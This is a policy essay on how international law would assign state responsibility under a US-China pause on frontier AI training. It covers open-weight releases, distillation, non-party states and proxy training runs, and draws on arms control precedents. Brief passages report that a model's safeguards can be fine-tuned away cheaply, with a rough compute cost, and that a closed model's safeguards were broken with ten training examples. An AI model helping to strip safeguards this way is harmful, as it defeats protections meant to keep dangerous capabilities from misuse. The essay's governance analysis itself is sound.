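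According to the International Law Commission's commentary, a state that fails to prevent the publication of information it was obliged to keep from being published is not necessarily in continuing breach, because publication may defeat the purpose of the obligation. The release of model weights is very similar. By the same reasoning, the breach would be complete soon after the company posted the weights, and the copies in circulation would be its lasting effects.

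However, the company's own download page is still up, and new users download the model from it every day. Keeping the page up looks like a continuing act, which China could order the company to end. The most sensible answer may be to treat the page separately from the copies already in circulation. China would have to get the file taken down promptly, and it would owe reparation for those copies. Speed matters because a takedown within an hour might prevent most of the spread, while one after a month would prevent very little.

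The treaty's choice of verb could change this analysis. A ban on "publishing" weights most naturally covers the release, while a ban on "making weights available" also covers leaving them online. The broader ban would apply from the treaty's first day to every old model still on a public server, including the many Chinese models on Hugging Face, and the United States could be in breach for hosting them. Drafters who preferred the broader verb would need to exempt models that were already public.

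Article 15 covers composite breaches, in which an obligation treats a series of acts as wrongful when taken together. Ten permitted releases that together spread a lot of capability would be a composite breach only if the pause prohibited such a series. The article fits a limit on total training better, since a lab could train a model in several stages that exceed the limit only when combined.

Even then, only the stages after the pause began would count by default. If a lab had used 8 × 10^23 FLOP before the pause and another 4 × 10^23 during it, the model's total of 1.2 × 10^24 would exceed a limit of 10^24. But two-thirds of the training would have taken place before the lab's government had promised anything. A treaty therefore needs a separate rule for models that already exist.

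### How the MIRI draft treats old weights

The draft by Scher and colleagues has such a rule, which caps any further training of an AI created before the agreement at 10^23 FLOP. The lab in the previous example would exceed this cap if a half-trained model counts as already "created".

The draft lets people run old models, which by mid-2025 already included 50 to 100 trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Its other controls would still affect the largest ones. The weights of Kimi K3 would take up about 1,400 gigabytes even when compressed to four bits each. The draft requires any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory to be in a monitored facility, so a company would generally need such a facility to run K3 at full speed. A trillion-weight model compressed in the same way would need only 500 gigabytes and could run unmonitored.

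Leaving old models alone is reasonable only if running them is not too dangerous. Scher and colleagues accept that if a model could cause catastrophic harm just by being used, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. In August 2025 they did not think existing models obviously posed this problem. Newer evidence is less reassuring. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding from September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, that American model had been considered too dangerous for general release.

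The chairmen also say that a user can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip, $3,000 buys 1,500 hours, or about 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP at half the chip's peak speed. That is well below the 10^22 FLOP at which the draft starts to require approval. The cap on further training would therefore do almost nothing to keep the safeguards in place, though it would prevent large improvements to an old model's abilities.

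The cap also applies to each training run separately. One company could add 9 × 10^22 FLOP to a public model and publish the result, and a second could download that and add as much again. After five such steps the model would have received 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP of further training without any run exceeding the cap. In Party states, inspectors would have to approve every step and could refuse, but steps taken elsewhere would need no approval. The cap should therefore count all the further training a model has received since the pause began.

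### Does the draft restrict publication?

Articles I to XIV of the draft contain no ban on publishing weights. The closest provision is Article VIII, which bars Parties from sharing or "publishing" prohibited research. That would cover a paper explaining a forbidden training method. Whether it would cover the weights of a model trained that way is less clear, since the weights don't describe the method. A large model trained by well-known methods would involve no prohibited research.

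A Party accused of breaching Article I by publishing an open-weight model would have the stronger argument. The article forbids Parties to permit activities that materially advance towards superintelligence "as described in this Agreement", and the agreement does not describe publication as such an activity.

Arms control treaties contain wording that would close the gap. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever". The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly forbids transferring chemical weapons to anyone, directly or indirectly. Posting a file for anyone to download is arguably a transfer to everyone who downloads it, even though the publisher never learns their names. The draft regulates chip transfers in much this way but has no equivalent rule for models.

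### Why export controls let published weights through

Export controls usually don't apply to published material. Under American rules, software and technology that anyone can obtain without restriction generally count as "published" and need no licence. This makes sense if the aim is to keep something from particular foreigners, because there is no point in withholding what they can already download. However, a company that needs a licence to send a file to one customer may be able to publish it for everyone without one.

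The rescinded AI Diffusion Rule would also have left published weights uncontrolled. In August 2026, Cheung and Wang wrote that the US government had no legal tool for controlling any model weights.

The general rule has exceptions. Since 2020, for example, American export law has covered certain files for making guns on 3D printers even when someone posts them online. A ban on publishing weights could be harder to defend in court. Courts have treated computer code as a form of speech, but have not settled whether a file of weights would count. Scher and colleagues point to a 1979 case in which the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such a ban was constitutional.

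China moved further towards regulating releases on 16 October 2026, when it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that the tests for large models include training with 10^26 FLOP, having at least 2 trillion weights, or ranking among the global top ten in certain assessments. Kimi K3 would meet the second test. The draft would also prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

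The proposal would not stop most open releases, though. It exempts technology that is already public and simplifies licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A separate duty to register some overseas transfers took effect immediately. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Stricter rules are possible. At a roundtable held by China's Supreme People's Court in May, one scholar proposed that companies in principle not publish core technology that bears on national security.

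These rules could make it easier to hold China responsible under a pause, because licensing a forbidden release would itself be a breach. It would be a weak excuse for China to say that the licence was issued automatically, without an official decision about the particular model, because China would have chosen to make the licences automatic.

### The publisher's state or the user's?

The argument for holding the publisher's state responsible is that before a release, only one company has the weights and that state can stop it from publishing them. Afterwards, every government would have to watch its own users. The spread is also foreseeable, since the company publishes the weights so that people will copy and change them.

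The Chinese government has encouraged open-source AI. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that China's cabinet called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence" and that state investment funds support leading developers. Xi Jinping praised open source in a speech the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. This encouragement probably would not make a particular release an act of the Chinese state, because nobody has shown that officials instructed Moonshot to publish. But it would be hard for China to claim, after such encouragement, that it had not expected the weights to spread.

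On the other hand, a user who retrains a model makes an independent choice, often on hardware that the publisher's state cannot reach. If a company in Texas exceeds the limit by retraining a Chinese model, American officials can inspect the site, but Chinese officials cannot. Holding China responsible would also give the United States less reason to supervise the company.

A strict rule would also put the benefits of publication at risk. Gomes argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) that open weights are one of the few ways for poorer countries to build their own AI services. He cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and that 30 of those countries offer the chips AI needs. If governments restrict access without offering an alternative, he expects users to turn to smuggled chips and unsupervised providers. He also points out that closed models can be tampered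 with. In one experiment, researchers broke the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model by training it on ten examples through the company's own service, for less than $0.20.

That experiment supports openness less than it first appears to, because OpenAI can close a customer's account or withdraw the model, whereas Moonshot cannot withdraw K3. Gomes's point about access is stronger, but it mostly supports publishing small and medium-sized models that countries with few chips can run. An engineer at Zhipu similarly told Cheung and Wang that few people have enough computing power to use the largest Chinese models at a threatening scale.

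Because the pause is reciprocal, it also matters whether a breach puts one side ahead. If China secretly trained a model and kept it, it would gain a lead over the United States. If a Chinese company publishes the model, American companies get it on the same day, so the United States has less reason to fear that China has pulled ahead. The United States may still be worse off, since criminals and countries outside the pause get the model too, and the company may have kept a better version for itself.

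It makes most sense to hold the publisher's state responsible for the release and the user's state responsible for later training. Holding the publisher's state responsible for every later modification would be excessive, and it could be impossible to prove which published model a modified one came from.

### An American company retrains a Chinese model

Suppose the United States and China adopt the MIRI draft and it takes effect on 1 March 2027. In June, an American software company downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro and, without telling anyone, trains it further in Texas using 3 × 10^23 FLOP. This takes about a week on 1,000 H100s running at half their peak speed.

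China is not in breach, because Moonshot trained and published the model before the pause. The run is three times the cap on further training, so the United States has to answer for it, and the model's Chinese origin would be no defence. If American officials knew about the run and did nothing, they permitted it. If the company deceived them, the United States could argue that it had not permitted the run, but it would still have to explain why nobody sent the advance report that the draft requires.

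A smaller run of 5 × 10^22 FLOP is lawful if American and Chinese inspectors both approve it in writing, so a Chinese official could veto an American company's improvements to a Chinese model. At 5 × 10^21 FLOP, the company needs no approval, even if it is training the model to ignore its safeguards.

Suppose that Moonshot had finished the model in February but published it in April. The outcome would be the same under the current draft. If the draft also banned publication, China could be in breach for the release and the United States for the later training. Neither breach would excuse the other, and the two governments would have to settle what each owed for its own breach. China's breach would probably be more serious, because people in every country could download the original model, while only one company had the retrained version.

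If the American company then published its version, Chinese companies could lawfully download and use it, because the draft has no rule against using a model that came from a forbidden run. China could therefore complain about the breach while its own companies benefited from it.

### Copying a closed model through its answers

A company can also acquire some of a model's abilities without having its weights. MeriTalk's *Congress opens inquiry into Chinese AI and data security concerns* explains that in distillation, developers send a model tens of thousands of questions and train another model to imitate the answers. In April 2026 the White House accused China of running industrial-scale campaigns to copy American models this way. The House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigators found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect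 the answers.

The chairmen conclude that much of China's apparent progress depends on such copying. It is hard for outsiders to judge how much. Kimi K3 ranks above Fable 5 on the coding leaderboard, which suggests that copying does not explain all of the progress, although a single leaderboard is weak evidence.

For a pause, copying a model differs from releasing open weights mainly because the copied model's owner never agreed to share it. If a Chinese lab used false accounts to copy an American model, China would be the natural state to answer for spreading the capability. It would make little sense to blame the United States unless it had promised to make its labs guard against copying and had neglected to do so. The evidence would also be better than for open weights, because the American lab has records of the accounts and their questions. The lab can also cut off access before the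 copying is complete.

Distillation could still be lawful under a pause. A limit on training counts the operations that adjust the new model's weights. It does not clearly count the operations the older model used to produce the answers that the new one learns from, although these save the copier a lot of work. A Chinese lab could therefore stay below 10^24 FLOP and still close part of the gap with an American model trained on far more.

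Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could notice when a model is trained on another model's answers, because they would see the training data for any run above 10^22 FLOP. Those runs would also be limited to approved techniques. The draft counts data generation among the methods used to create frontier models, so the coalition's technical body could refuse to approve training on another model's answers. It would then have to decide how to treat ordinary web pages, many of which already contain AI-written text.

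## What if a country or lab outside the pause trains a frontier model?

If the United States and China were the only Parties to a pause and a French company trained a frontier model, none of the three countries would be in breach. Both Parties would still lose some of what they had hoped to gain by stopping. Whether either could start training again would depend on whether the agreement had a clause for this case.

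### What a treaty can ask of outsiders

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state without its consent. This rule is also customary law, so it protects France, which never joined the convention. An outsider can still accept a duty in writing under Article 35, as a country that hosts data centres, like Malaysia, might. Rights are easier to grant, because Article 36 presumes that an outsider agrees to a right the Parties intend to give it, such as access to approved AI models, unless it indicates otherwise.

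A pause binds companies only through their governments, so if France stayed out, a French company would be free to train a frontier model unless France chose to stop it. A foreign lab is less clearly outside the pause if a Party's company owns it. Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American owner, so the United States might be responsible for it as the home state even if Britain stayed out.

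A pause between two governments would probably start with many countries and labs outside it. After the September summit, García Herrero (2026) wrote in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* that neither the US nor China intended to slow down and that Europe and the rest of the world had no part in the conversation.

Finke suggests that if an outsider had a realistic chance of overtaking the Parties, they might be able to end a pause under the general rule on fundamental changes of circumstances. But that rule normally excludes changes the parties foresaw, and negotiators would surely foresee this one. The Parties would be safer writing a clause for it into the agreement, as the naval powers did between the world wars.

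### The naval escalator clause

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of Britain, the United States and Japan. France and Italy declined to accept those limits (New Zealand Herald, *Japan's Naval Threat*, 1938), so the other three wanted a way to respond if either built a larger fleet.

Article 21 of the 1930 London Naval Treaty (reproduced in Papers Past), known as the "escalator clause", let a party exceed its limits if it believed that new warships built by a country outside the treaty materially affected its national security. The party had to tell the others how much it would add and why, but it did not have to wait or get their agreement. The others could then make a proportionate increase.

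The parties used it loosely in 1936, the treaty's last year. Britain decided to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it should have scrapped, and the United States and Japan also announced increases. According to the New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936), the real reasons for the American and Japanese moves had to do with Japan's plans in Asia. In December the head of the British navy, Samuel Hoare, told Parliament that Britain might also keep five old cruisers, because no country would want to scrap serviceable ships at such a tense time (Hansard, 1936).

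When Japan wanted to keep extra submarines, it cited the "present international situation" and did not name any outsider's ships, according to a memorandum by Turner and Dooman, two US State Department officials. The United States had suggested that Japan use Article 21 and accepted that Japan was the "sole judge" of its own security. The parties had used a clause about outsiders to relax their limits on one another. Similar wording in an AI pause would let China cite a French training run and resume its own training, which would entitle the United States to follow, and neither country would be in breach.

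The United States, Britain and France signed a successor treaty in March 1936, after Japan had walked out of the negotiations. It limited the size of ships and guns instead of the number of ships. The text, reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, was drafted more carefully than its predecessor. Article 25 let a party respond only after an outsider had authorised, built or acquired a ship that exceeded the limits. The party could then depart from the treaty only as far as its security required, and it had to state precisely what it planned. The parties would consult to keep the departures small, and nobody could act until three months after the first notice. A separate clause covered other changes of circumstances, but a party could not invoke it in response to another party's lawful shipbuilding.

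The treaty also contained an automatic adjustment. It limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 if any member of the earlier Washington treaty had not accepted the 14-inch limit by April 1937. Japan did not accept it, so the limit rose without anyone having to accuse Japan of wrongdoing. Britain had feared a worse outcome and, according to a US State Department telegram, planned to urge Japan not to force others to use the escalator clause and "so bring the whole Treaty system to the ground".

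### The battleships Japan would not discuss

In early 1938 the three signatories heard that Japan was building 46,000-ton battleships, according to Time, while their own limit was 35,000 tons. They asked Japan whether the reports were true. Japan was not a party to the treaty, so it had no duty to answer, and it refused to say.

The US secretary of state, Cordell Hull (1938), admitted in a telegram that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship, but argued that Japan's refusal to give information itself affected American security. In its formal note, summarised in Papers Past's *Naval Force*, Britain treated the refusal as confirmation that the reports were substantially correct. France was more cautious. According to another State Department telegram, its embassy told the other two governments that it had been unable to confirm the reports and asked them to consider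 the consequences of a first departure from the treaty.

Hull had wanted no upper limit on the size of battleships. After three months of talks, the signatories agreed on 45,000 tons. Duff Cooper, the minister responsible for the navy, told the House of Commons that this was more than Britain had wanted but the lowest figure the signatories could agree on (Hansard, 1938). Britain planned to stay at 40,000 tons for the time being, and it signed a similar protocol with Germany. Italy accepted the new limit in December (UK Parliament, *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936*, 1938).

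The suspicion was correct, but the reported figures were too low. In November 1937 Japan had begun building the Yamato, a battleship of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

The clause worked reasonably well in 1938. It let the signatories respond to an outsider without blaming one another, and they kept a common limit until war broke out the following year. But three months of talks did little harm because battleships took years to build, whereas a training run could start and finish in that time.

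### Trade limits and withdrawal

Environmental treaties more often try to change what non-members do. *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023) lists two common methods: requiring members to encourage others to join, and restricting trade with countries that do not meet the treaty's requirements.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, did the latter. According to an OECD paper, these chemicals cause the same damage wherever someone releases them, so a large outsider could have undone much of the members' work. Under the original text of UNEP's *Article 4*, members had to stop importing the chemicals from outsiders within a year of the protocol's entry into force. From 1993, developing-country members could not export them to outsiders. Members also had to list products containing the chemicals, and those that did not object to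 the list had to ban imports of these products from outsiders too.

Brack explains that a country outside the treaty escaped the restrictions if it submitted data and the members found that it was complying with the controls. It therefore had a reason to cut production even if it did not want to join. Every UN member has since joined, though the trade rules were only one reason. Poorer countries also received money and extra time to comply.

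Under an AI pause, the equivalent of the import ban would be a ban on companies in Party states buying access to an outsider's over-limit model. That would make such a model less profitable but would do little to discourage a government that wanted one for its army.

Arms control treaties usually let a member withdraw instead. The typical clause allows this if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised the country's "supreme interests". In 2002 the United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which it had signed with the Soviet Union. George W. Bush's main public reason was the danger of missile attacks by terrorists or "rogue states", not a breach by Russia. The clause therefore covered a threat from outsiders without mentioning them, but using it ended the whole treaty, whereas the naval escalator clause had allowed a limited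 response.

### Should the Parties catch up or stop the outsider?

Finke's July 2026 paper starts with the case of a country outside the pause that was far behind. The country acquires enough chips for a training run at the pause's limit and begins to build a data centre for them. Finke wants the Parties to have enough time to stay ahead, and therefore allows a Party to withdraw after giving notice.

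Finke bases the length of the withdrawal notice on how long data centres take to build. The fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale data centre would take 12 months, but one company completed a frontier facility in about four. Finke therefore recommends four months' notice, which is shorter than in most of the 86 international agreements examined in an earlier study. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

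This calculation assumes the outsider still has to build its data centre. If it already has one, the Parties may have only as long as the training run takes. Finke also assumes a limit roughly equal to what one large American data centre contributes to a frontier run today. The limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, 10^24 FLOP, is far lower, and many existing clusters could exceed it within days. Such a run would not put the outsider ahead, because the Parties would still have the much larger models they trained before the pause. An exit condition should therefore depend on how close the outsider is to the existing frontier, not on whether it has passed the pause's limit.

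Scher and colleagues would rather stop the outsider than let the Parties catch up with it. Under their draft, requests to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders would face a presumption of denial, and sales of other advanced chips would need authorisation. They would also consider stopping outsiders from renting chips in Party states. They hope that the right to own chips will persuade countries to join. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the draft has no general exemption for outsiders that comply. They do suggest a special arrangement for Taiwan, which could declare itself bound and accept inspections, as it does under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without being a member.

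If an outsider continued training the model, Article XII of the draft would authorise "Protective Actions". A Party would normally first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It could then sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips or bomb the data centre, if this was necessary and proportionate. The other Parties would promise not to retaliate.

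China and the United States can promise not to retaliate against each other, but they cannot waive France's rights. Countries are largely free to refuse to sell their chips, but the UN Charter forbids them from bombing another country except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence could arrive too quickly for states to wait before defending themselves. Most lawyers would probably still not regard a training run as an armed attack. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

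The Security Council could instead order every UN member, including those that haven't joined the pause, to stop training models above the agreed limit, much as it did for weapons trafficking in Resolution 1540. This might work against South Korea or the United Arab Emirates, but France, Britain and Russia could each veto an order that would bind them.

The two proposals differ mainly over what the danger is. Letting a Party resume training when an outsider catches up makes sense if the Party fears falling behind a rival. But if it fears that any superintelligence would be uncontrollable, a second training project only adds to the danger. The naval clause suited the first fear, because a bigger British battleship did not make a Japanese one more likely to sink Britain's fleet.

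### Who could be the outsider?

France, the United Arab Emirates and South Korea are among the more plausible countries to train a frontier model outside the pause. All three have developers that train large models, and all three depend heavily on American chips.

One way to judge how close they are is by how long their clusters would need to match the training run behind Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The table assumes that each chip does 9 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the figure used earlier for Nvidia's B200.

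| Country | Example of a large model | Nvidia chips announced or approved | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral Large 4 (2026) | About 18,000 for Mistral, near Paris | 12 months |
| UAE | Falcon 180B (2023) | Up to 35,000 for G42 | 6 months |
| South Korea | SK Telecom's A.X K1 (2025) | About 50,000 for the government | 4 months |

These are plans and approvals from 2025, so some of the chips may not be running yet. The frontier has also advanced since Grok 4. But the table shows that the need for chips alone would not keep a determined outsider from the frontier for long.

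**France** has the most independent developer of the three. Mistral trains its own models and planned the Paris cluster to rely less on American cloud companies, though it still bought the chips from Nvidia. The French government has promoted Mistral as a European alternative to American AI, so it might be reluctant to make the company stop training for a deal that the United States and China had negotiated without France.

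**The UAE** has already exceeded the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. An Abu Dhabi government institute used about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion weights, on 3.5 trillion tokens. The institute rented up to 4,096 chips from Amazon for the training. The much larger Stargate cluster would help an Emirati developer less than its size suggests, because OpenAI is due to operate it.

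**South Korea** may have the most computing power. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the country's government and four of its largest business groups, though no single developer would have them all. The government has also paid several teams to build models from scratch, so that the country does not have to rely on American or Chinese ones.

Russia would be harder for Washington to influence, but sanctions have left it with few advanced chips, and it would probably need China's help to get many more. Scher and colleagues note that China's own chip industry is still emerging. If both Parties refused to supply an outsider with chips, it would have almost nowhere else to buy them.

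However, the Parties could not easily enforce that refusal by themselves. A Taiwanese company makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, a Dutch company makes all the machines that print their finest features, and South Korean companies make much of the memory. A pause between only China and the United States would therefore need these places to cooperate in keeping chips from others outside the pause.

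Cutting off supplies would also leave outsiders with the chips they already have. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve. At that rate, an outsider could match Grok 4 after two years with about 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take the French cluster around 40 days. Their estimate that a deal between China and the United States would last perhaps a couple of years therefore looks reasonable. It could last longer if the Parties stopped publishing their research, since outsiders now learn a lot from it.

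### When is an outsider really a proxy?

A Party could stop training at home and secretly have an outsider train a model for it. The outsider might need money, chips or staff from the Party, and the Party would want the finished model. These links also occur in ordinary business, so identifying evasion depends on their details.

| Link | Looks like ordinary business | Suggests a proxy |
|---|---|---|
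| Money | A Party's investors buy shares in the lab | The Party's government pays for the forbidden run |
| Chips | A manufacturer sells them under a normal licence | Officials reserve chips for the run, knowing what it is |
| Staff | Engineers emigrate and take new jobs | A lab in the Party sends a team that later returns |
| Model | The Party buys the same access as other customers | The Party receives the weights first, under an earlier agreement |

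If a Party's government directs a private lab abroad to carry out the training run, the run counts as that Party's own act under the usual control tests, even though the lab's country never joined the pause.

The Party is harder to hold responsible if the proxy belongs to another government. Suppose the United States asked the Abu Dhabi institute to train a forbidden model. The run would be the UAE's act, and the UAE would have broken no promise. The general rules on assisting or directing another state, Articles 16 and 17 of the Articles on State Responsibility, apply only if the state being assisted or directed commits a wrongful act, so the United States could argue that neither applied. It would still be responsible if its own officials carried out part of the training, and China could argue that the arrangement evaded the pause in bad faith. Even so, a Party might find a foreign government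 a safer proxy than a private company.

Negotiators could close this gap with wording from older treaties. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, nuclear-weapon states may not help any non-nuclear-weapon state make a bomb, including states outside the treaty. The 1936 naval treaty banned oversized ships built "by, for or within the jurisdiction of" a party. The word "for" covered ships that a party ordered from a foreign yard, and "within" covered ships that its own yards built for an outsider. The treaty, as reproduced by NavWeaps, also barred parties from transferring their warships to foreign navies. A pause could forbid a Party to have an over-limit model trained for it abroad, to help an outsider train one, or to take the weights of one that an outsider has trained.

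Such a rule could be hard to apply to G42. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company and took a seat on its board, and G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. It also needs American licences for its best chips. If G42 trained a frontier model during a pause, China would have good reason to suspect American involvement. But these links show that G42 depends on American companies and officials, not that the American government ordered the training run. Almost any country or lab that might train a frontier model outside the pause uses Nvidia chips, so a test based on chips alone would treat nearly all of them as American proxies.

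China would have a stronger case if the American support began after the pause, or if it was for that particular run. The best evidence would be an agreement made in advance to give the weights to the US government. China could ask to see the funding contracts and chip licences. If Washington refused, China might reasonably draw the kind of conclusion Britain drew about Japan's battleships in 1938. But Britain used that conclusion to relax its own limit, not to accuse Japan of breaking a treaty. A refusal might justify a similar precaution by China, but would not be enough to prove that the United States was behind the run.

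## Which rule of responsibility would keep a pause standing?

A pause is more likely to last if each government has a reason to police its companies and neither faces blame for a run it could not have stopped. No single rule of responsibility achieves both. As *Where is my mind?*, an essay on how courts establish a state's intent, points out, the obligation itself sets the standard of conduct, so negotiators could choose among four rules:

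- Strict responsibility: a government answers for every over-limit run by its companies.
- Directed runs only: it answers for a company's run only if it ordered or controlled that run.
- Reasonable steps: it answers if it did too little to prevent the run.
- Halt on notice: it answers if another Party tells it about a run and it fails to stop it.

### What each rule makes a government do

Suppose, for illustration, that policing AI companies costs a government 10 units a year and cuts the yearly chance of an over-limit private training run from 20% to 5%. A finding of breach does the government 100 units of harm, counting sanctions, lost trust and the risk that its rival resumes training.

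Under strict responsibility, a government that does no policing can expect to lose 20 a year, and one that polices can expect to lose 5. Policing saves 15 and costs 10, so it is worthwhile. This assumes that every run is discovered. If fewer than two-thirds were, policing would save less than it costs.

If a government is responsible only for training runs it directed, policing its companies does not reduce its responsibility. If there is a 20% chance each year that at least one of its companies will break the limit, the chance of at least one breach within ten years is 89%.

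The reasonable-steps rule can work better than strict responsibility if a tribunal can reliably tell careful governments from careless ones. A careless government then expects to lose 20 a year and a careful one nothing, so policing saves 20. If the accuser can prove carelessness only half the time, the saving falls to 10, which just covers the cost of policing. If the tribunal is so poorly informed that it finds fault after half of all runs, however careful the government was, policing saves only 7.5, less than it costs.

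The halt-on-notice rule gives a government a reason to know who can switch off each large cluster, but no reason to look for training runs. A breach is fairly easy to prove by comparing the date of the warning with the date the machines stopped.

| Rule | Yearly saving from policing, which costs 10 | Chance of a finding against a diligent government within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strict responsibility | 15 | 40% |
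| Directed runs only | 0 | None, if the tribunal makes no mistakes |
| Reasonable steps, reliable tribunal | 20 | None |
| Reasonable steps, tribunal finds fault after half of all runs | 7.5 | 22% |
| Halt on notice | 0 | None, if it halts every run in time |

The 40% in the first row is the main drawback of strict responsibility. A diligent government has a 95% chance of getting through any one year without a private run, but only a 60% chance of getting through ten. A pause between two such governments is more fragile, because a breach by either can put it at risk, and the chance of at least one breach within ten years is 64%.

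*An Economic Analysis of State and Individual Responsibility under International Law* (Posner and Sykes, 2006) compares a state's responsibility for its citizens to an employer's liability for its staff. Making the employer liable changes little if employees can pay for the harm they cause, employer and employee can freely agree on how to share the cost, and victims can collect from the employee. These conditions would rarely hold for a pause. No AI lab could pay for the collapse of the agreement, and an American court would struggle to collect from a company in Shenzhen.

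Posner and Sykes conclude that a state should answer for its citizens only if it can monitor them cost-effectively and remedies against the citizens themselves are inadequate. Under a pause, those remedies seem clearly inadequate, but whether states could monitor cost-effectively depends on how well they can track large clusters. Posner and Sykes also warn that liability can discourage useful activity. A government facing strict responsibility might ban training well below the limit to be safe.

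### Hiding behind other suspects

All of these rules will deter less when the evidence about who was behind a run is weaker. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this problem for cyberattacks, with several potential attackers and one defender. At most one attacker gets the chance to attack, and it does so if its gain outweighs the added risk of punishment. The defender then receives an imperfect signal about whether an attack took place and who was responsible. It benefits from punishing the culprit but is worse off if it punishes an innocent party, so it retaliates only when it is confident enough.

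The defender can raise a false alarm, miss a real attack or blame the wrong attacker. In 1998 the US military found intrusions into its networks coming through Abu Dhabi. Investigators at first suspected Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. An over-limit run in an Abu Dhabi data centre could mislead investigators similarly.

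The model's main result is that one attacker's aggression encourages the others. If North Korea attacks more often, the defender becomes quicker to suspect it after any attack. Other attackers are then less likely to be punished, so they attack more too. American officials say that Russian military hackers exploited this suspicion at the 2018 Winter Olympics by using North Korean internet addresses.

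Baliga and colleagues show that better intelligence can weaken deterrence, although it usually strengthens it. In one of their examples, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first it fails to detect a third of Israeli attacks. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. Iran then learns to detect the attacks it had been missing, but they look like Saudi attacks. It can no longer be sure enough to punish either country, and both attack whenever they can. Similarly, satellites that found more suspicious data centres without showing who was using them could make a pause harder to enforce.

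A defender does better if it can commit in advance to how it will respond. It should generally promise harsher retaliation than it would choose after the event, but not for every kind of evidence. In another example, a defender that can't commit retaliates half the time, whether the evidence is moderate or strong. A defender that can commit retaliates three-quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after moderate evidence, because once the threat has deterred most attacks, a larger share of the moderate signals are false alarms.

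Baliga and colleagues use this result to argue against a proposal to hold governments responsible for every cyberattack launched from their territory. The same criticism applies to a pause that holds a host state responsible for every run on its territory, because a data centre's location is weak evidence of who is using it.

The model fits a pause only roughly. It separates attackers from defenders, whereas each Party to a pause could both cheat and accuse. It also leaves out communication before retaliation, although a pause would probably have inspections and a way to ask questions. And it assumes the defender wants to punish a known culprit, whereas a government that values the pause might prefer to overlook a small breach.

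The main result still matters if a company and its government are treated as separate suspects. As unpoliced companies break the limit more often, any particular run becomes weaker evidence that the government directed it. Holding governments responsible only for runs they direct could therefore encourage those runs as well as private ones.

### How sure must an accuser be?

Suppose, again for illustration, that governments direct 10% of over-limit runs. Suppose also that investigators would find that the company received a large state loan just before its run in 80% of directed cases and 30% of undirected ones. Out of 1,000 runs, 100 would be directed, and investigators would find a loan in 80 of them. They would also find one in 270 of the 900 undirected runs. The chance that the government directed a run preceded by such a loan is therefore 80 in 350, or 23%.

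Even with the loan as evidence, the company is still more than three times as likely to have acted alone as not. The accuser would need six independent pieces of evidence this strong to be more than 95% sure that the company did not act alone.

If policing cuts private runs from 20% to 5% a year and the government directs as many runs as before, the share of runs it directs rises from 10% to 31%. The same loan would then raise the probability of state direction to 54%. A government that polices its companies well therefore finds it harder to pass off its own runs as private. This gives its rival a reason to trust it more, but it also gives a government that plans to cheat a reason to police badly.

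Since the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice has required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity. It does not express its standard of proof as a percentage. In the Srebrenica case, Bosnia argued that it only had to show its claims were more likely true than not, while Serbia wanted proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Court required fully conclusive evidence both that genocide had occurred and that it was attributable to Serbia. For the charge that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide, the Court required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation.

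Lawyers disagree about how distinct these standards are. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) suggests that phrases such as "fully conclusive evidence" may be other names for familiar standards, the highest of which is proof beyond reasonable doubt. *Revisiting the Standard of Proof for Charges of Exceptional Gravity* (2023) finds that the Court applied its strict standard to genocide with little flexibility, although evidence of intent is hard to get.

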